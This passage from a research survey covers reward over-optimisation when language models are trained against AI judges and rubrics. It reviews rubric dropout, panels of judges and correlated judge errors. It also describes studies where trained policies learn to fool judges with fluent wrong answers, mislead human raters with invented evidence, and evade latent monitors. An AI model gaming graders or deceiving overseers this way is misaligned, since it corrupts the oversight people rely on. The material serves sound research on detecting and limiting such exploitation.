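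These are good results on an easy version of the problem, because most of the features leave visible traces in the text and each run had only one. The evaluation covered only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The clean score also comes from a language model, so that model's biases count as quality, as the gold model's did in the earlier experiments. In a check of 24 training steps, two of the researchers graded answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

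### How far a panel can stand in for people

The exploitation rate relies on the assumption that a person would also reject a criterion that three language models reject. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on about 3,200 criteria in each field that medical or scientific experts had marked as met or not met. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which is the average of one score for "met" and one for "not met". Both missed cases and false alarms lower each score, and a perfect match gives 100.

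| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three panel judges together | 80.5 | 80.3 |

A score of about 80 is respectable, because experts also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports equivalent scores of 57 to 73 for pairs of physicians, depending on the topic. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports 72.8 between physicians on a sample of the English cases, and about 67 between those physicians and automatic graders. These figures suggest that no grader, human or machine, could score close to 100. They come from different questions, so they do not show that the panel agrees with physicians more than physicians agree with one another.

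The panel did not match the experts any better than the strong training judge did. When the panel and the strong judge disagree about a criterion, the human labels therefore give no general reason to trust the panel more, which is another reason to conclude little from the strong judge's exploitation rate. Using three judges instead of one had no measurable benefit.

The weak judge was only about four to six points behind the panel in this test, yet most of the new credit it gave during training was false. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had optimised against any of these judges. A small difference between judges on ordinary answers can become a large one when training rewards a policy for exploiting a judge's mistakes. Likewise, the panel may agree with people on ordinary answers but not on answers from a policy trained against a similar judge.

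The human labels also cover only the marking of individual criteria. The finding that training made answers worse overall depends on the panel's judgement without a rubric, which the team did not compare with human preferences. Other work suggests that such judgements can depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared the same science policies with the untrained model. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of cases and the other in 90.3%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of cases. When Ryu and colleagues changed the evaluating judge's prompt, the rate at which one of their trained policies beat the original rose from 14.3% to 65.2%.

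## Experiments that drop or draw criteria at random during training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Anthropic to replace human labels with a language model's judgements. Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm using short written principles drawn at random, without any human labels for harmfulness.

The researchers drew principles at random in two stages of training. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each pair. The researchers trained an approval model on these comparisons and on human comparisons for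 helpfulness, and trained the assistant against it by reinforcement learning.

Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, according to an approval model trained on human comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. They report that drawing from 16 principles in the comparison stage made the approval model "notably more robust" than using one principle throughout, but they give no figures for this qualitative impression.

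Drawing principles at random did not stop over-optimisation. Assistants trained for too long replied too harshly to harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. One likely reason is that the draws ended before reinforcement learning began. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being labelled the less harmful of two under one principle, and a 50% chance under another. An approval model trained on many labels from both principles learns to predict about 70%. The policy then trains against a fixed score that reflects the average of the principles.

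### Removing part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026 by Minglai Yang and colleagues at Scale AI and four universities, moves the random draw into reinforcement learning itself. The name comes from dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that no part comes to rely on another. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the training judge marks every criterion in the prompt's rubric for each answer.
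2. The algorithm removes a random fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three. It removes the same ones for all 16 answers.
3. Each answer's reward is the weight of the kept criteria it meets, divided by the weight of all the kept criteria.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and makes the above-average answers more likely.

The algorithm randomly chooses which criteria to remove at each step, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. The same criteria are removed for all the answers being compared, because with separate draws an answer could come out ahead only because its draw omitted a criterion it had failed. The method adds no judge calls, since the judge already marks the whole rubric in one call.

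### What the removal does to the training signal

Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the average effect of dropout is only a change of scale. For a given answer, let dₖ be its mark on criterion k (1 or 0) minus the group's average mark, and let wₖ be the criterion's weight. The answer's lead over the group on the full rubric is the sum of all the wₖdₖ. If the algorithm removes each criterion independently with probability f, the lead on the kept criteria has

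mean = (1 − f)·Σ wₖdₖ

variance = f(1 − f)·Σ wₖ²dₖ²

Averaged over the random drops, a response's lead equals its lead under the full set of criteria times a constant, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. Dropout therefore adds noise but leaves the average target the same, as does any random draw from a fixed pool.

The noise is largest when an answer's lead comes from one criterion. Suppose answer A is four points ahead of the group on a single criterion, and answer B is one point ahead on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of two points. A's lead is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's lead has a standard deviation of 1 and is above zero 94% of the time. Noise slows learning, so a policy should be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition and say they have not established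 it as the mechanism.

The calculation leaves out GRPO's last operation, which divides each lead by the spread of rewards in the group. The spread also depends on which criteria remain. Take two answers and a rubric with only two criteria, of weights 5 and 1, and ignore the three-criterion minimum. Answer C meets only the heavy criterion and answer D only the light one. On the full rubric, C's standardised advantage is +1. Under 50% dropout there are four equally likely cases:

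| Criteria kept | C's advantage |
|---|---|
| Both | +1 |
| Only the heavy one | +1 |
| Only the light one | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The average is 0.25. If C met both criteria and D neither, C's advantage would again be +1 on the full rubric, but its average under dropout would be 0.75. So dropout also changes the average update, and it weakens a lead that rests on few criteria more than one spread across many. The effect should be much smaller with the 30 or so criteria of a real rubric, but it could help the method in a way that does not depend on noise.

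### Results in medicine and science

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to 1,000 prompts from the hard part of HealthBench and 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark, using the test prompts' own rubrics. The gold judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so developers would not normally train against it.

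Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives gold scores in per cent, and "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
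| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most in science with the 8-billion-parameter model, where it removed only about a quarter of the decline. By step 600 the policy trained without dropout had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, and the one trained with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4. In medicine the gains were small, and the smallest model gained nothing from 50% dropout. Peak scores barely changed in most settings, but rose by two or three points in science for the largest and smallest models.

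The researchers ran nearly every configuration only once. They trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and its late scores were 26.2, which is the one in the table, and 23.1. The lower score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout, so chance could explain a three-point gain in any single setting. The pattern across settings is somewhat stronger evidence. The run without dropout had the lowest late score of the three in five of the six settings. If dropout made no difference, that would happen in five or more settings about 2% of the time. With the lower medical score in the table, the count drops to four, and four or more would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

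The team also tried other dropout fractions on the largest medical model. Late gold scores were 28.7 at 20% dropout, 28.5 at 40% and 27.7 at 60%, compared with 28.2 without dropout. By the variance formula, 40% and 60% add the same amount of noise, so noise alone does not explain why 40% scored above the baseline and 60% below it. The researchers suggest that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

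In the largest science model, most of the improvement came from criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the gold judge passed 41.9% of criteria asking for a comparison when the policy was trained without dropout, and 55.9% when it was trained with 50% dropout. For criteria asking for an example, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%. The policy trained without dropout had come to write mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training its science answers all reached the length limit. Its training reward was still 94.8%, compared with 95.7% with dropout, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the difference.

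### Giving some criteria more weight

Developers could also reweight criteria instead of dropping them. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that the current policy can learn from. For example, a criterion that half the answers in a group meet gets more weight than one that nearly all of them meet, because the first does more to separate good answers from bad.

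In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, POW3R had a late medical score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary rubric, and scored lower at every checkpoint the researchers compared. Its peak score of 31.0 was almost the same as the ordinary rubric's. The researchers suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit the criteria on which answers differ most, so putting extra weight on them speeds up the exploitation.

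This is weak evidence against reweighting, because it comes from one run and the difference is smaller than the gap between the two identical 4-billion-parameter runs. The team also tested a reduced version of the method. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes POW3R as averaging over categories of criteria and smoothing the weights over time. The team left out both features, and omitted the category averaging because RubricHub does not label categories. Tyagi is an author of both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the poor result.

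### Requirements that appear more than once

Dropping a criterion has little effect if the rubric repeats it in other words. One of the medical prompts is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of the 16 criteria in its rubric concern the upper age limit. One is that the answer should note that the injury is uncommon after age 5 and very rare after 7, another is that it should explain the decline after 5, and the third is that it should have a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

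If the algorithm drops each criterion independently half the time, all three criteria that reward covering the upper age limit disappear together with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If it drops exactly eight of the 16, the probability is 10%. The policy therefore still earns something for covering the limit on most steps. Block Dropout, a variant from the same team, keeps or drops such criteria as a block, so the requirement disappears on about half the steps. The team groups criteria in advance by similarity of wording, using a threshold that they set by judgement and did not tune.

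This repetition greatly weakens ordinary dropout. In a test on saved answers to eight science prompts, the team found that dropping half the criteria removed only 20% of the variance in reward between answers, so half a rubric ranked the answers almost the same way as the full one, with a correlation of about 0.89. The team estimates that dropping criteria in blocks raises the share of variance removed to about 30%.

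With 50% dropout, blocks raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is doubtful. The team ran both kinds of dropout twice for that model and compared the later pair, which scored 25.9 with blocks and 23.1 without. In the earlier pair, blocks did worse, scoring 25.1 against 26.2. The average gain over both pairs is 0.9 points.

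### Errors that survive any draw

Dropout changes which criteria count but not how the judge marks them. *MetaRubric* tested GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in these experiments, by deleting the required content from answers the judge had credited but leaving the general statements around it. The judge still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases. A newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 69.8%.

A policy that learns to write such general statements scores well on whichever criteria remain. This exploit has the same effect in the variance formula as a broad improvement, so dropout adds relatively little noise to its score. Dropout works best against tricks that satisfy only a few criteria, and those tricks already receive the least reward under a long rubric.

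*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that methods that act during training also leave faults in the rubric uncorrected. The nursemaid's elbow rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If that criterion is dropped on half the steps, the policy is still rewarded for including the phrase on the other half and is never rewarded for leaving it out.

Dropout also keeps the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points. When the reward counted a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, the same edit lowered it by 0.3 points. Randomly dropping criteria would leave the average reward for naming an item roughly unchanged. The paper's comparisons did not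 include dropout, so it is unknown which approach works better in training.

### Whether dropout prevents the decline or delays it

In science, the three largest policies all peaked near step 200, so dropout did not make the decline start later. Dropout might still have only slowed the decline, with scores eventually falling just as far. To check this, the *Rubric Dropout* team extended the 8-billion-parameter runs from about 1.3 passes through the training data to two. The run with 50% dropout stayed ahead in both fields. This is evidence against a brief delay, but it cannot rule out a longer one.

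The team also compared runs at the same level of overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the gold judge rejects. When 35% of science criteria were overclaimed, the gold score was 50.8% without dropout and 52.5% with it. The team takes this as a sign that dropout leads to a better trade-off rather than just delaying the same one. However, the comparison can't show much, because equal overclaiming almost guarantees similar gold scores. The training judge passed almost everything the gold judge passed, so the gold score nearly equals the training judge's score minus the overclaimed share, and the training judge's score was similar in all the runs.

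*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a different pattern from an independent test. The test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained for 600 steps with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It used the same dropout fractions and late window, and added a chat benchmark (Arena-Hard) and a multiple-choice science exam (GPQA Diamond).

| Benchmark | Late, no dropout | Late, 50% dropout | Fall from peak, no dropout | Fall from peak, 50% dropout |
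|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 67.41 | 69.54 | 3.38 | 3.16 |
| ResearchQA | 79.56 | 81.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.71 | 44.95 | 3.23 | 2.52 |
| HealthBench | 53.76 | 55.33 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

Dropout improved the late score on all four benchmarks, including the exam, where correctness doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But it raised the peak by about as much, so the fall from peak to late average hardly changed. In this study, dropout improved the policy throughout training but did little to reduce over-optimisation.

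There was also much less over-optimisation for dropout to prevent. On ResearchQA, the score without dropout fell by less than half a point, whereas the original team's model of the same size fell from a peak of 63.2 to a late average of 41.6. The studies used different judges, data and training settings, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these with certainty. It fits the earlier evidence that GPT-4o-mini is an unusually exploitable training judge, and suggests that replacing the judge may help more than dropping criteria.

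Xia and colleagues also found that two other changes improved chat more than dropout did. Their own method sorts criteria into a few broad groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, compares answers separately within each group, and then averages the results. It scored 72.46 late in training. Replacing the rubric with Skywork-Reward-V2, an approval model trained on preferences, raised the late score to 77.08, and adding the rubric reward to that model's score gave 78.12. Arena-Hard compares answers by overall preference, which favours an approval model, but the result fits the theory that a different kind of proxy helps more than another way of sampling the same criteria.

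Neither study shows dropout preventing over-optimisation. At best it made the decline smaller, and a developer with a held-out judge can avoid most of the decline by keeping an earlier checkpoint. In all six of the original settings, the best checkpoint without dropout had a higher gold score than the late average of either dropout run. The difference was about ten points in science at 8 billion parameters. Choosing the best of about thirty checkpoints by gold score overstates how good it is a little, but not by ten points. Dropout is more useful to developers without such a judge, who do not know when to stop training.

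## Measurements of how often different judges make the same mistake

Adding a second judge, or keeping one out of training, helps only if the judges err on different outputs. Researchers measure this by giving many language models the same questions, or the same answers to grade, and comparing their mistakes.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is how often two judges give the same verdict, but much of that agreement comes from both being right. In this invented example, four judges mark ten answers as acceptable or unacceptable. A cross shows a wrong verdict.

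| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | | | | | | | | | |
| B | | ✗ | | | | | | | | |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | |
| D | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | |

A and B agree on eight of the ten answers, and so do C and D. But A and B never make the same mistake, so each could catch the other's, while C and D make four mistakes each and share three of them.

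Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two judges have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and independent errors, they are both right or both wrong on a share a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the answers. The measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency equals 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. For judges A and B, expected agreement is 82% and error consistency is −0.11. For C and D, expected agreement is 52% and error consistency is 0.58. When two judges are equally accurate, as in both these pairs, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

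On multiple-choice questions, two models can choose different wrong answers, so researchers also count how often they pick the same option when both are wrong. This doesn't work for accept-or-reject verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same item always match. For numerical scores, researchers usually subtract a reference rating, such as a person's, from each judge's score and correlate the differences.

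*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that the last method can find shared error where there is none. Suppose two judges and the human ratings all have independent errors with variance 1. Both remainders include the same human error, so they have a correlation of 0.5 even though the judges' own errors are independent.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so a reference is necessary. Two references with independent errors would solve the problem, but such references are hard to find. The two held-out models they tried as references had a correlation of 0.42 with each other on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

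### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of job applications that they had models rate.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
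| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have by picking wrong options at random, and on Helm 97.5% of pairs did. Some wrong options appeal to both people and models, which explains part of the excess, but a policy could exploit that appeal too. In the third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job. The errors of two typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Kim and colleagues measured those errors against their own ratings of 450 pairings, so noise in the human ratings probably raised the correlation.

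Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On HuggingFace, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A judge from another company may therefore offer little protection if both models are very capable. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

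Shared errors also distort grading. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions where the key was wrong.

### Judges favour models that err as they do

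Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined error consistency in two ways. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has m options, the agreement expected by chance is

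p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA then applies the same correction as error consistency. If both models average 60% on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 37.8%, so an observed agreement of 60% gives a CAPA of 0.36.

To test whether similarity affects grading, the researchers had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although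 the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and its results are correlations. A causal test would require making a model less similar to others without also making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

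### How many judges a panel is worth

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. The panel also showed less bias towards any one model family.

Later studies examined how much independent information such a panel contains. The variance formula for averaged proxies implies that k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are as precise as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. This quantity is the panel's effective number of judges.

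Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on textual inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with a known better answer. Kohli's panel appears in the first two rows below.

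| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Textual inference | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| The same nine models | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 |

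Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes in either study. In Kohli's inference test, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Combining judges of different capability helped more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

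Mistakes in the reference labels may account for much of the correlation among the best judges. If three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are also wrong, each judge appears to be about 92% accurate, like the leading models in the table, and the judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for their small open judges and found almost no effect, but those judges were only about 63% accurate, so wrong labels caused only a small share of their apparent errors. Label mistakes could also exaggerate the trend with capability that Goel and colleagues found.

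Unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. For cases where several judges accept the same false claim, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking risky acceptances against source documents instead of adding more judges.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the inference tasks. But the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the kind of human error that matters most for approval models.

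The effective number can also be misleading, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a group that makes the same mistakes. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on some pairs of answers where judges prone to position bias had strongly supported the other answer. As they increased the share of reversed labels to 20%, the panel's majority verdicts became less reliable, but its effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

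Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the judges fail at once, which is the figure that matters when an answer must reach every judge's pass mark. For example, if three judges each accept 10% of bad answers, and any two of them have 2% in common, every pairwise correlation is 0.11. The share of bad answers that all three accept could still be as low as zero or as high as 2%.

### When a panel beats its best member

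A panel can be more accurate than the judge a developer would otherwise have used without being more accurate than its best member. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items in the first inference dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the panel was less accurate than the best judge, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. More elaborate voting rules recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its judges' errors weren't independent.

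A majority vote can be less accurate than its best judge, even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time. The vote's accuracy rises to 90% if the two weaker judges are right 75% of the time, and to 92.8% if they are right 80% of the time. Correlated errors reduce any gain from voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

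A more independent panel is not always more accurate, either. On RewardBench, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%, despite an effective number almost three times as high. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the leading models were less accurate, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% to their 68.0%.

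Panels are most useful when their members are about equally accurate, or when a developer has no trusted labels for finding the best one. They can also protect against one judge that fails badly. *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) tested panels of up to 13 open models and found that an average designed to resist outliers beat the ordinary average when some judges erred in a consistent direction. The ordinary average was best when errors were harmless noise. Resisting outliers does not help if most of the panel shares a bias, because the accurate judges are then the outliers.

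When a panel of judges is used for optimisation, its effect on inflated scores may matter more than its accuracy. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers that a very small model gave to school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, on average across the five (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answer. Five other rules, including taking the minimum score and penalising variance, were not clearly better than the plain average at finding correct answers. The model solved only 3% of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

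### Errors that appear only under optimisation

Almost all of these correlations come from ordinary outputs, not optimised against any judge, so they may be a poor guide to the outputs that training produces. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, and their errors are independent except when an answer contains a trick that fools both. If the trick appears in one bad answer in 1,000, their errors have a correlation of about 0.01, and the judges look independent. If training makes the trick appear in half of the bad answers, the correlation rises to 0.82. But if the trick fools only the judge used in training, the correlation stays at zero, and the second judge still rejects 90% of the bad answers. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from a sample of ordinary outputs. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, a small difference between judges on ordinary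 answers became a large one during training.

One proposed direct test uses systems that hide a known bad behaviour. Researchers would take several methods of detecting the behaviour and train the system against one of them. They would then measure how much less often the system misbehaves and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour. Both figures are needed to interpret a fall in alarms. Suppose a system misbehaves in 40% of cases before training and a detector not used in training catches 80% of them, so it raises an alarm in 32% of all cases. If alarms fall to 8% after training, the system may misbehave in 10% of cases, with the detector still catching 80% of them, or in 20% of cases, with the detector catching only 40%.

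*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports a version of this test in which training against one kind of detector mostly left other kinds working.

The closest experiment on judges that grade answers is in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using rewards from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The models learned to write fluent solutions containing mistakes. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

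Wang then gave wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges to a Llama judge that had not been used in training. He measured how often they fooled it on a scale where 0 means as often as the original policy's wrong answers and 1 means always. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, scoring 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the two stronger judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the "wrong" answers from the strongest judge's runs were correct ones that the marking program had misread. A mistake that fools a strong judge may be more convincing to any judge, which would make a held-out judge least useful where the training judge is already strong. Wang also cites an earlier study by Zhou in which errors transferred across judge families.

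Gains from milder optimisation seem to hold up better under a different judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's instructions using scores from one company's judges, then used another company's model to grade the results. On 12 test tasks, the gain was 0.129 on the second judge's scores, compared with 0.069 on the original judges' scores. With so few tasks, this shows only that the improvement was not limited to one company's judges.

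*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares judges on 556 pairs of outputs sampled across training runs. Two judges agreed 88.0% of the time, and a third agreed with them about as often. This is evidence that agreement does not collapse under optimisation. But these are raw agreement rates, and judges all misled by the same exploit would agree just as often.

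## Observations of human raters and released systems

Approval models learn from people's judgements, and researchers usually measure the errors of other judges against those judgements too. Mistakes that people tend to make can therefore become shared errors.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes a policy better at its task or only more convincing. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

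The team trained three policies of about 7 billion parameters, each on a different score:

- For reading, a general approval model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI answers.
- Also for reading, a task-specific approval model that had learned from people's ratings of answers and arguments.
- For programming, a reward for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another.

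The team recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from the policies before and after training, without knowing which policy had written each output. The team paid them more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
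|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last column compares the two versions of the policy only on questions that both got wrong.

If correctness stayed the same, the first two columns imply that almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approval is the share of outputs that raters accept, whether correct or wrong. With correctness fixed, the rise in wrong outputs accepted is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in wrong verdicts, or about 8, 11 and 14 percentage points of all outputs. The share of outputs that were correct and accepted changed by about +1, −5 and 0 points, with the fall occurring for the task-specific model.

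These raters' judgments were a held-out measure, but they shared the training score's weaknesses, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that all three policies had improved. Only the answer key, which doesn't depend on how convincing an output is, revealed the problem.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes to read answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). They found its invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the policy on true correctness instead, it was correct more often and misled raters far less often.

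The researchers also tried a probe on the policy's internal activations. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in an earlier model deliberately trained to write them, but on the new policy the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted faults may therefore be a poor held-out measure for faults that arise in training.

### What the policy and its judge could see

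Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two features of the reading task not described in the original paper. The approval models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The policy received a passage cut to about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question.

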